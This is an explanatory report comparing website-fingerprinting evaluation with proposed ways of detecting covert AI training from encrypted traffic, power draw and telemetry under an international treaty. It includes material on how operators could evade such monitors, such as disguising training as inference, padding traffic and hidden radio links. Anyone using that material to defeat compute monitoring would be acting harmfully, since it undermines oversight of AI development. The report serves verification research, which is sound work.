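# Lessons from website-fingerprinting evaluation for treaty monitoring of encrypted AI traffic

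## How website fingerprinting works and how it is scored

Website fingerprinting means working out which web page someone is visiting from the size, direction and timing of their encrypted packets, without breaking the encryption. A page full of pictures and scripts produces a different sequence of packets from a page of plain text, and each page produces much the same sequence every time it loads, so an eavesdropper who has recorded a page before has a fair chance of recognising it. In *Website Fingerprinting in Onion Routing Based Anonymization Networks*, Panchenko, Niessen and colleagues trace the idea to 1996, when Wagner and Schneier pointed out that encrypted web connections might reveal their content this way. Researchers have since studied it mostly as a threat to privacy, and they call whoever does it the attacker.

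An inspector could also use this technique to monitor a treaty that bans certain kinds of AI training. The inspector could copy a data center's encrypted traffic and, without being able to read it, try to tell from its pattern whether the operator was running a banned job. The accuracy figure for such a detector would come from tests much like those used in website fingerprinting, where many accuracy figures fell when researchers repeated the tests under less favorable conditions.

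### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption on the ordinary web hides the content of a page, but not the fact that two machines are exchanging data, how much they exchange, or when. IETF's *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (2020) also lists leaks that let an eavesdropper identify the site without fingerprinting, including the server's name, which the browser may send unencrypted when it opens a connection, and the queries it uses to look up the server's address.

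Tor, an anonymity network, closes these leaks. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed such network for web browsing. A Tor user's traffic passes through three relays, mostly run by volunteers: a guard, a middle relay and an exit. The user's software encrypts the data in layers, so the guard receives the user's address but not the destination, and the exit receives the destination but not the user's address. An observer between the user and the guard, such as an internet provider, sees only that the user is connected to Tor.

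Tor also splits its traffic into cells of about 512 bytes. Earlier attacks on simpler systems had relied heavily on packet lengths, which are nearly useless when every cell is the same size. The watcher can still count cells, note which way each one travels and time them. Tor became the standard test case because an attack that succeeds there must work from the pattern of the traffic alone, and because it exposes the link between a person and the site they visit, which Tor is designed to hide.

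### One attack, step by step

*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) describes an attack that follows the field's typical procedure and that researchers still use as a benchmark.

The attacker first chooses the pages to recognise, called the monitored set. Sirinam and Juarez used the home pages of the 100 most popular sites in the Alexa ranking. (Nearly all studies of "website" fingerprinting use only each site's home page.) The attacker then loads each page many times over Tor. In their study, ten low-end computers on a university campus loaded each page 1,250 times, with a script driving the Tor Browser. The computers worked through the list in rotating batches of 25 visits, which spread the visits to each site over time and so captured some of the changes sites make to their pages.

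For each visit, the attacker records a trace, which is the sequence of packets with their sizes, directions and times. Because some page loads fail, Sirinam and Juarez discarded traces with fewer than 50 packets and those with no traffic in one direction. They then kept only the sites with at least 1,000 usable traces, which left 95 of the 100.

They then discarded the packet sizes and times and kept only the directions, so each trace became a list of 5,000 numbers, with +1 for a packet from the user and −1 for a packet to the user. They padded shorter traces with zeros and cut off longer ones, about 8,100 of the 95,000. In preliminary trials, adding packet lengths had brought no noticeable gain.

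The attacker now trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new ones to classes. Deep Fingerprinting uses a convolutional neural network, a design developed for recognising objects in images. The network slides a set of short filters along the list of directions. Each filter responds strongly to a local pattern, such as a few outgoing packets followed by a long incoming burst, wherever it occurs in the trace. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives a probability for each site. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the true labels and adjusts the filters to reduce the error. Image networks commonly use a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Near the input, this would have erased every incoming packet, so Deep Fingerprinting uses a different function in the first layers. Training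 took 64 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Last, the attacker records the traffic between the victim and the guard, splits the recording into separate page loads and runs the classifier on each one. Splitting it is hard if the victim has several tabs open, and Sirinam and Juarez, like most of their predecessors, assumed the attacker could do this.

On undefended Tor traffic, the classifier identified the correct site 98.3% of the time. Sirinam and Juarez had held the test traces back from training, but these came from the same ten machines and the same crawl as the training traces, so the test did not measure accuracy on a stranger's traffic. It was also a closed-world test, meaning that every trace belonged to one of the 95 training sites. In an open-world test, the user may also visit pages outside the monitored set, most of which are absent from the training data. For their open-world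 test, Sirinam and Juarez added a training class of single visits to as many as 20,000 other sites, then tested the network on visits to 20,000 further sites. They counted a trace as a monitored visit only if the network's highest probability was for a monitored site and exceeded a threshold they had set.

### Four outcomes and four scores

When a classifier only has to decide whether a visit was to a monitored page, each decision has one of four outcomes. A flagged visit is a true positive if the page was monitored and a false positive if it was not. A visit that is not flagged is a false negative if the page was monitored and a true negative if it was not. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 page loads, 100 of them to monitored pages.

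| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored page | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Any other page | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of monitored visits that raise an alarm (90 / 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of unmonitored visits that raise an alarm (45 / 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (90 / 135, or about 67%).

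So a classifier that is 94.5% accurate can be wrong in one alarm out of three. A classifier that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate on the same data, because 900 of the 1,000 visits were to other pages. Someone acting on an alarm would want to know how likely it is to be correct, which is what precision measures. Precision falls as targets become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same, so Shadbeh and colleagues report r-precision, which is precision for a stated ratio r of non-targets to targets.

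Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more targets. Sirinam and Juarez tested a classifier on traffic they had disguised with WTF-PAD, a defense that adds dummy packets. It reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68 with the threshold set for precision, and a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.96 with the threshold set for recall. On undefended traffic, it achieved a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94 at the same threshold. However, 9,500 of the 29,500 traces in the open-world test set, or nearly one in three, were visits to monitored sites. That is a far higher share than an eavesdropper looking for a few forbidden pages could expect.

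In closed-world tests, "accuracy" has a slightly different meaning. The classifier picks a page from a list instead of answering a yes-or-no question, and accuracy is the share of traces it assigns to the right page. The same accuracy is more impressive on a longer list, because blind guessing scores 1% on 100 pages and 0.13% on 775.

### From 3% to over 90%

Herrmann and colleagues made the first attack on Tor in 2009, using a list of 775 pages. Panchenko and colleagues report that the method was right more than 90% of the time on systems with a single relay but 2.95% of the time on Tor, chiefly because it depended on packet lengths. In 2011 Panchenko's group reached 55% on the same list with new features built from volume, timing and direction. Some of the improvement came from better data. Herrmann's limit of 90 seconds had cut off 36.4% of the pages before they finished loading, and raising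 it to 600 seconds lifted the old classifier's score from about 3% to 7%. Two later attacks, described in *Touching from a Distance* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues) and *Improved Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Wang and Goldberg), measured how many edits it takes to turn one trace into another. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) puts both at over 90% on a list of 100 pages. The attacks had improved, but the list was also much shorter, so the 55% and the 90% are not directly comparable.

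### Perry's critique and the reply

In 2013, Mike Perry of the Tor Project argued in *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* that the newer papers claimed far too much. His post shifted the debate from the classifiers to the tests used to evaluate them. One of his complaints was that the tests covered too few pages. Wang and Goldberg had used 100 pages for their closed world and 1,000 for their open one, whereas the web has more pages than any search engine indexes. Perry also counted at least eight common traffic patterns for a single page, depending on whether the browser has cached parts of it, runs scripts and blocks advertisements.

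Perry's other complaint was about false positives. He took a classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and supposed that one visit in 1,000 was to a censored page. About nine in ten alarms would then be false. The errors would also be systematic, because an innocent page that resembles the target will set off an alarm every time anyone loads it, and repeated observation will not expose the mistake. An inspector would have the same problem, since a lawful workload whose network traffic looked like that of forbidden training would trigger the detector day after day.

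Tao Wang, the lead author of one of the papers Perry criticized, replied in the comments below the post. He wrote that no sensible attacker would treat every alarm as proof of guilt. Suppose a government wants to know which of 1,000 Tor users published a certain blog post, and knows when it appeared. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the classifier would probably flag the author and about two other people, and one more post would probably be enough to identify the author. Wang also denied that the false positive rate must rise when users can visit more pages. He said the graph Perry had cited as evidence, from Panchenko's study, showed the effect of giving the attacker more training data, and that the study had no result on users who could visit more pages. Perry conceded only that knowing the time and the suspects in advance would reduce the problem of false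 alarms, and he called that a very narrow case.

Wang's argument is stronger for targeted searches, and Perry's is stronger for dragnets. Settling the question of scale required experiments, which Juarez and colleagues ran the following year. They first listed what the successful attacks had assumed: that the user opens one page at a time, that nothing else is using the connection, that the attacker can see where each page load begins and ends, and that the attacker can train on the same browser version and kind of network as the victim's. Then they broke several of these assumptions one at a time, and accuracy dropped sharply. They also measured the problem Perry had raised about rare targets. Like Perry, they said they were not dismissing the attack as a threat, but they objected to the scenarios in which others had scored it.

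The dispute has now run for thirteen years, and some researchers have worked on both sides of it. Marc Juarez, the lead author of the 2014 critique, also co-wrote Deep Fingerprinting. Wang defended the attacks in 2013, but wrote five years later that they had failed in large open-world settings against people who seldom visit sensitive pages, because their designers had aimed for recall and neglected precision. Wang (2018) then tried to improve their precision. He also co-wrote the 2026 study by Shadbeh and colleagues, which tested attacks against real Tor traffic and found them highly effective, whereas an earlier study by Cherubin and colleagues had found that they worked only for small monitored sets. The field is instructive for anyone who has to judge a detector of covert AI training because, for more than a decade, people who disagreed about how well the attacks work reran one another's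 tests under changed conditions and published how much the scores changed.

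## Proposals and evidence for detecting AI training from encrypted traffic

No international agreement in force appears to use network monitoring to check for AI training. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, present their network tap as preparation for "potential" agreements, and the binding AI laws they cite deal with acceptable uses, transparency and testing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviewed ten methods, from satellite imagery to tracking the location of chips, but did not include network taps. Anyone judging a detector for AI training has to work from proposals and from experiments on related problems.

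### Where an inspector could tap

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for the arithmetic that AI requires. Each server holds several accelerators, and a fast network connects the servers. An inspector could copy the traffic between accelerators, between servers, or between the data center and the outside world.

The links between accelerators, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and between each accelerator and its memory carry the most information. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think a tap on these links would be very difficult to build because data moves at terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. Adding a tap would mean redesigning or modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data center.

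Data passes between servers through network cards, cables and switches at about 100 gigabytes per second. These parts are more modular and their specifications more open, so a tap is easier to fit, but it misses data that stays inside a server. Baker and colleagues warn that this may limit its value. They say that keeping margins of error small might require a tap or sensor for every AI chip in every data center, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

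Links out of a data center are the easiest to monitor because there are few of them. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on these links to hash all traffic for later checks. However, a training run that fits inside one data center need not send its internal traffic outside, so monitoring only the outgoing links could miss the run entirely. The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of covert work out, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work itself.

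The three positions also differ in how much of the traffic the inspector would find encrypted. Traffic to and from the outside world is normally encrypted, but Cankaya and colleagues note that unencrypted traffic inside data centers is not unusual. Operators could encrypt internal traffic too, whether to hide something from the inspector or just to protect trade secrets.

### The rhythm of a training run

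Training repeats one cycle, called a step, many times. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model, then work backward through it to compute gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model's parameters. To speed this up, operators usually run many copies of the model in parallel, give each copy part of the batch, and combine the gradients at the end of the step. Each copy has to send its gradients and receive the combined result before it can update its parameters, which produces a burst of traffic at each step.

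In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated the size of the traffic burst for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips for most of the main training run. At 16 bits per gradient, a copy must send about 812 gigabytes per step and receive the same amount. A step takes about 6.2 seconds, so the average is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The run used 16,384 chips and lasted 54 days, which amounts to roughly 750,000 bursts at one per step.

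Other traffic flows between the bursts. A model too large for one server has to be split, and if the operator splits it by layers, each server passes its intermediate results to the next. If the operator splits individual calculations instead, the chips exchange so much data that they normally need to be in the same server. Training jobs also save checkpoints, snapshots of the model from which they can resume after a failure. These should appear as occasional large transfers to storage. For Llama 3.1, the parameters alone would take up about 812 gigabytes. An outer tap could not reliably detect a file of that size leaving, because a single 100-gigabit link, which Cankaya and colleagues call typical at the edge of a data center, could carry it in just over a minute.

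Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, involves no gradients. Its prompts and answers travel as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 would take in at most about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic. They extrapolated this figure from published speeds for 16 chips and call the extrapolation a major source of error, although even a thousandfold error would leave a wide gap.

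The gap is this wide only between groups of chips that each hold a whole model. Within a group, the chips exchange intermediate results during inference as well as training, and the traffic can be heavy. A tap inside the group would have to distinguish training from inference by timing, since training traffic follows regular steps and inference traffic follows the arrival of requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

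### The nearest thing to a live test

The best evidence from a working cluster comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of whom work for Huawei Cloud, wanted to find out why training jobs slowed down on a platform whose customers do not disclose how they set up their jobs. The platform's network switches can copy passing traffic to a separate server. For each flow (a transfer from one address to another), the resulting record includes the start time, duration, size, source, destination and the switches it crossed, but not the content. The researchers' diagnostic program, also called LLMPrism, uses these records, which resemble the traces used in website fingerprinting.

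The program first puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so this step can split one job into several groups. The program then uses the platform's own map of its hardware to merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. An outside inspector would need the operator to supply that map.

Next, the program measures the gaps between flows. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps, so an algorithm that detects sudden changes can mark where each step begins. The program then counts the different flow sizes within a step. It classifies two GPUs as passing results from layer to layer if their flows are all one size, and as exchanging gradients if the sizes vary. The end of the gradient exchange marks the end of the step. This holds even when the job overlaps communication with computation, because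 each step still finishes with gradient traffic.

Jiang and colleagues have run the system in production since October 2024. They report that it identifies training jobs, and how each job divides its work, with 100% accuracy from one minute of traffic. It reconstructs the timing of the steps with an error below 0.3%.

The grouping procedure labels every group of communicating GPUs a training job, without checking for other workloads, so the 100% figure is not the accuracy of a training detector. The assumption is safe on a platform built for training, but in a data center that also ran inference, a chatbot spread over several servers would also be labeled training. In website-fingerprinting terms, the setting is a closed world with only one class. The study gives no false positive rate for lawful workloads other than training, which is the number an inspector would most need.

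Nobody appears to have published a test of network-only detection of large training runs on a live cluster that was also doing other work. LLMPrism shows that the rhythm of training is visible in flow records from a real network, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. Its grouping step might also help with a treaty that permits training below a certain size. Under such a treaty, an alarm that detected training without estimating its size would be of little use, because much of the training in the building would be lawful. The number of chips in a group, multiplied by the time they spend working together, gives an upper bound on the job's computation.

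### Reading the traffic or limiting it

Neither of the two main proposals for network monitoring relies on fingerprinting. Baker and colleagues want the inspector to read the traffic. Network taps are one of six largely independent layers of verification in their scheme. The others are security features in the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

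In the sketch by Baker and colleagues, the two sides first install tamper-evident taps that both have vetted. The taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the small programs, called kernels, that the chips execute. Sampling is necessary because a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The inspector reruns some of the kernels on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the kernels do what the operator claims. The inspector then checks whether the recorded data is consistent only with the code the operator declared. Baker and colleagues call this last check an unsolved problem.

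They also write that taps would be useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys. LLMPrism suggests that this is too strict, because flow records without content were enough to reconstruct the steps of a training job. But a detector that works without keys cannot perform the check against the declared code and can give only a statistical verdict. Baker and colleagues already expect off-chip monitoring, even at its best, to suit only agreements that can tolerate a relatively small amount of undeclared computing. If the detector were limited to sizes and times, the agreement would presumably have to tolerate more.

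Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the network so that large-scale training becomes impractical. The operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128. Chips within a pod could communicate at full speed, but the pod's connection to everything else would be too slow to carry gradients, though fast enough for prompts and answers. Inspectors could check the cabling in person and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code.

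Scher and Thiergart's worked example starts from the 131 gigabytes per second that training Llama 3.1 would need. They divide this by 10,000 to allow for training methods that communicate less, which leaves 13.1 megabytes per second. They then suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, or one megabit, to make even that kind of training about 100 times slower. Inference needs 85 kilobytes per second. The original training figure is about 1.5 million times what inference needs, but the final limit is only about one and a half times as much. Compressing the tokens would restore some of the margin, and Scher and Thiergart present the numbers as an illustration. Still, the example shows that allowing for better training methods can remove most of a large margin.

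A limit this strict would also hinder lawful work. Loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take about 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods at full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that handle images or video might not fit under the limit. The pods would also need shielding against hidden radio links, because a connection about as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training.

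A bandwidth limit still avoids most of the classification problem, because the inspector only has to establish how many bytes can cross a boundary, not interpret their pattern. Scher and Thiergart doubt that patterns alone would be reliable against a state, which could accept 20% slower training to make it look like inference, though a hundredfold slowdown would defeat the purpose.

### Power draw and hardware counters

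Researchers have separated training from other work more successfully by measuring the chips themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and sampled the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Both teams trained a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a current probe, but fitted a model only to the work the operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different.

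| Study | Hardware | Classes | Training in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, mostly in the cloud | Training or not | 867 of 1,404 runs (62%) | 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall, 3.06% false positive rate |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 GPU | Training, inference, non-AI work | 510 of 930 traces (55%) | 97% accuracy on AI models absent from the training data |
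| Kimpson | One H200 GPU | Declared work or anything else | 188 scored episodes hidden in one day of recordings | All 188 detected, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These results are good, but the conditions were favorable. In the two studies that used labelled examples, more than half of the recordings were of training. An inspector at a law-abiding data center would find no covert training, so every alarm would be false. Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours is based on a single alarm and applies to a single GPU. If 10,000 GPUs each behaved the same way, the inspector would receive more than 1,000 alarms an hour.

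The experiments were also small. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and the largest machines Rahman and Tajdari used had eight GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training trace contained at least one complete update of the model's parameters, the most recognisable part of training, but an inspector who records five seconds at random may not capture a complete update.

Deliberate disguise lowered the scores further. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% to 87% of training hidden by the hardest methods it had not seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp caught 48% to 88% of training under the hardest disguise, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during the parameter update raised this to at least 98%.

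Kimpson's approach, which follows a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart, matters most for a treaty because it does not require examples of violations. An inspector may never obtain a real one, but could record declared work and look for departures from it. Kimpson found that the method fails if the recordings are incomplete or if the operator secretly trains while the inspector is making them. In principle, an inspector could do the same with network traffic by recording the flows of declared inference and flagging traffic that does not match.

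One result suggests that traffic data would help detect training. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training when it was spread over several GPUs, and they attribute this partly to communication between the GPUs. However, their nine readings include traffic between each GPU and its host computer but not NVLink traffic between GPUs, so the classifier may have detected the communication indirectly or relied on something else.

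Other work extends these methods to harder conditions, using signals that don't depend on the network. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect the regular pattern of training steps beneath a declared inference load, and that evidence accumulated over a long run exposes most disguised training within a day. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers an inspector who can trust neither the chip nor its host computer, and looks for signs of use in the timing of calculations and memory access.

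### What encrypted packets reveal about AI

Researchers have also applied traffic analysis directly to AI services. The eavesdropper in these studies watches the connection between a user and a chatbot. Many chatbots send each answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so the sizes and times of the encrypted packets follow the text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorized AI agents on company computers, summarizes the main results. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of a chatbot's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Microsoft's Whisper Leak (2025) inferred the topics of users' prompts from packet sizes and timing, and did so across 28 models. Another attack, AgentPrint, identified which AI agent had produced a trace with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.)

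*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) includes an experiment on groups of AI agents that work together on a task. A classifier identified the task from encrypted traffic with a balanced accuracy of 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the agents were connected, compared with 10% for guessing. (Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight, however many traces it has.) When the researchers removed every feature that depended on packet size or data volume, the classifier still scored 54.0% and 58.7%, because the order and timing of messages also revealed information about the task. The rhythm of training might similarly remain detectable if an operator padded its internal traffic to a uniform size.

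These classifiers, though, distinguished one use of a finished model from another, on links that would not normally carry training traffic, so none of them had to recognise training. *FLARE* (2025) comes closer. It tries to infer a model's architecture from wireless traffic in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and exchange updates over a network. However, the devices are already known to be training, which a treaty inspector would first have to establish.

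### The two problems compared

An inspector would have advantages that an eavesdropper on Tor lacks. Few organisations can operate thousands of accelerators, and a treaty could oblige them to accept taps at agreed points and declare what they run. The inspector could then compare the traffic with a declared workload instead of with everything a computer might do, which narrows the problem considerably. A large training run also lasts for weeks, whereas a page load takes seconds.

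The inspector's greatest disadvantage is the lack of examples. A website fingerprinter can record the page the victim will visit as often as needed, whereas an inspector can stage training runs on friendly hardware but cannot know how closely they resemble what a government would do in secret. The operator also controls the software, and has far more money and a stronger motive to evade detection than someone browsing the web. A false alarm could lead to an accusation that a state has broken a treaty.

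| | Website fingerprinting | Detecting covert training | For the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored parties | Potentially millions of users | A small number of operators | Easier |
| Position of the tap | Wherever the attacker can reach the user's connection | Agreed in advance | Easier |
| Information about lawful activity | Usually none | Declarations, perhaps with recordings of declared work | Easier |
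| Duration of the target activity | Seconds | Weeks or months | Easier |
| Labelled examples of the target | As many as the attacker cares to collect | No known violations, only staged ones | Harder |
| Opponent | A user who relies on Tor and its defenses | A state that controls the hardware and software | Harder |
| Cost of a false alarm | Wrongful suspicion of a user | Wrongful accusation of a state | Harder |
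| Published tests | More than a decade of attacks and retests | Apparently none of network-only detection on a live cluster with mixed work | Harder |

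## Closed-world and open-world tests

Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier to label power readings as training, inference or non-AI work. Its examples of non-AI work numbered only 25, one of them an idle chip. If it were given a program unlike any of the 25, it would still have to apply one of the three labels, and it might label the program as training. A closed-world test cannot reveal this kind of error, because it includes only the kinds of programs the classifier was trained on.

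### Why unfamiliar traces produce confident mistakes

Suppose an attacker trains a classifier on pages A, B and C, and the victim visits page D. The classifier cannot answer "D", so it names whichever of the three pages fits best. One might hope that it would at least report low confidence, but often it does not. A neural network such as Deep Fingerprinting gives each known page a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability of page A is

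P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 4 give page A a probability of 99%, and so do scores of −10, −15 and −16. In the second case the trace is a poor match for A, but an even worse match for B and C. The 99% means only that A is by far the best match of the three.

### A test on three users

Juarez and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on popular pages could do badly on someone's actual browsing. They trained it on 36 visits to each of the 100 most popular home pages in the Alexa ranking. In closed-world tests on such pages, it usually identified between 60% and 80% of traces. They then took the browsing logs of three people, chosen at random from 80 whom other researchers had paid to work in a simulated office. They picked 100 addresses at random from each log, loaded them over Tor and ran the classifier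 on 400 traces per person. They counted an answer as correct if it named the right site, even if the person had visited a different page on that site.

| User | True positives | False positives | Errors on sites outside the list | Errors on sites in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38/260 | 362/400 | 140 | 222 |
| 13 | 56/356 | 344/400 | 44 | 300 |
| 42 | 3/208 | 397/400 | 192 | 205 |

The two fractions have different denominators. For true positives, Juarez and colleagues divided the correct answers by the number of traces from sites "found in Alexa", presumably the 100 sites the classifier knew. For false positives, they divided all the wrong answers by all 400 traces. A visit to Facebook and a visit to an obscure blog therefore both count as false positives if they are labelled as Twitter. So 362/400 is not a false positive rate in the usual sense and is not comparable with the rates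 in other studies.

The last two columns of the table follow from these definitions. For User 3, the classifier was bound to get all 140 traces from sites outside the list wrong. The classifier's inability to label a trace "unknown" accounts for only 376 of the 1,103 errors, though Juarez and colleagues blame it for the high false positive count. The other 727 errors were on sites in the list. The classifier was trained only on the home pages of those sites, and Juarez and colleagues suggest that inner pages, meaning all other pages on a site, may be one reason for these errors. In the full set of browsing logs, about 5% of the addresses were home pages of the top 100 sites and 50% were inner pages on those sites.

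### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

Juarez and colleagues then added a checking step called Classify-Verify, adapted from research on identifying authors by their writing style. The classifier picks a page as before and estimates a probability for every page it was trained on. The checking step compares either the highest probability or its lead over the second highest with a threshold. If the value is below the threshold, the program discards the classifier's answer and returns "unknown". Juarez and colleagues chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, giving more weight to precision than to recall.

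They first tested this in an open world. The attacker tried to detect visits to Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, and the test included one visit to each of roughly 35,000 sites absent from the training data. The best threshold was a probability of 0.21, which is high compared with the 0.01 that each page would get from random guessing among 100 pages. False positives fell from 647 to 235, a drop of over 63%, with no loss of true positives. The two versions of the check did about equally well.

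The check did more harm for the three users. It reduced false positives to about 108, 32 and 41, but it also reduced true positives to about 31, 27 and 1. User 13 lost more than half of the correct answers. Wrong answers still outnumbered right ones for all three.

Juarez and colleagues concluded that Classify-Verify reduces the problem without solving it. The hardest cases were high-probability false positives, where an unmonitored page produced much the same traffic as a monitored one. A threshold can reject a trace that resembles several known pages about equally, but not one that closely resembles a single page.

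Another remedy is to train the classifier on a sample of other pages, as Sirinam and Juarez did with their extra class. This works better the more the sample resembles the pages the user later visits.

An eavesdropper can ignore a visit classified as "unknown", but an inspector using the method Kimpson tested would get an alarm, because that method flags anything unlike the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading, a normal stage of inference, out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged every window of it. When the reference included only answer writing, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was declared idle.

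Raising the threshold can stop these alarms, but it can also make the detector miss hidden training. In another test, Kimpson again fitted the model only to the writing of answers, but set the threshold using recordings that also included idle time. The model scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold had to be much higher. The detector then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on the declared work it was monitoring. An inspector could set the threshold too high in this way without any cheating by the operator.

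### What happens as the world grows

Juarez and colleagues used only home pages as the background in their open-world test. In *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (2016), Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues built a more varied collection of over 120,000 pages. They took links from Twitter, followed random links from popular home pages, picked results from web searches and added sites blocked in China. They chose about 1% of the pages at random as targets, which left 1,125 usable ones, and loaded each 40 times. They trained a separate classifier for each target to distinguish it from a background of other pages, which they increased in steps from 1,000 pages to 111,884.

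| Share of target pages reaching | 1,000 background pages | 111,884 background pages |
|---|---|---|
| Precision above 0.8 | More than 80% | About 40% |
| Recall of at least 0.5 | Nearly all | Less than 50% |
| Recall above 0.9 | 60% | Less than 5% |

Precision fell partly because targets made up a smaller share of the larger test. Recall does not depend on that share, so its fall suggests that the classifiers had to reject more genuine visits to exclude the larger number of similar pages in the background.

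The test conditions favored the attacker in two ways. Panchenko and colleagues had removed every other page on the target's own site from the background, and both scores fell further when they put those pages back. They had also trained the classifier on 90% of the pages, which nobody could do with the whole web. When they limited training to 5,000 background pages and tested on 20,000, only 20 of 1,000 target pages had no false matches, and when they tested on 100,000, every target page had at least eight.

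A false positive rate of eight in 100,000 is tiny, but the number of false matches can grow with the size of the world even if the rate stays the same. This supports both Wang's reply to Perry that the rate need not rise and Perry's worry that a larger world has more innocent pages resembling the target. Classifiers have improved since 2016. The best attack Shadbeh and colleagues tested reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 against real Tor traffic, with ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one.

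Panchenko and colleagues also found that a closed-world test can be misleading about which task is easier. When they trained classifiers to tell 20 websites apart, accuracy was 99% when repeated visits to the home page represented each site, and 82% when 51 different pages did. Recognising a single page therefore looked easier than recognising a whole site. The order was reversed in the open world, where precision held up well for whole sites as the background grew, but not for single pages. They advise an attacker to collect many different pages from a site instead of loading one page many times. By the same reasoning, an inspector should record many different training jobs instead of one job repeatedly.

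### When a closed world is a fair test

A closed world is reasonable if the attacker can list everything the user might visit. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (Overdorf, Juarez and colleagues, 2017) makes this case for onion services, sites reachable only through Tor. Earlier research had shown that an eavesdropper can tell a visit to an onion service from other Tor traffic, and there are few enough services that an attacker could probably record them all. Overdorf and colleagues tested three classifiers on the 482 services they could collect, when one scan had found about 4,400.

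Average accuracy was about 80%, but it varied widely between sites. The classifiers identified 47% of the sites more than 95% of the time, and 16% of the sites less than half the time. They usually confused a site with another of similar size. All three classifiers failed on 31% of the misclassified traces, so combining them helped only slightly.

If operators declared all their lawful workloads, an inspector would have a similar list, and identifying those workloads would be more like a closed-world problem. Covert training would still be outside the list, because the operator would have no reason to declare it.

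### Lawful work that resembles training

A detector tested only on training, inference and idle time would face a much wider range of work in a real data center. Work that shares the regular bursts of training is the most likely to cause false alarms. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that the same blocks of traffic recurred with consistent durations while a GPT model with 145 billion parameters was training. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, attribute such periodic traffic to operations like AllReduce, which adds up numbers from many machines and gives every machine the total.

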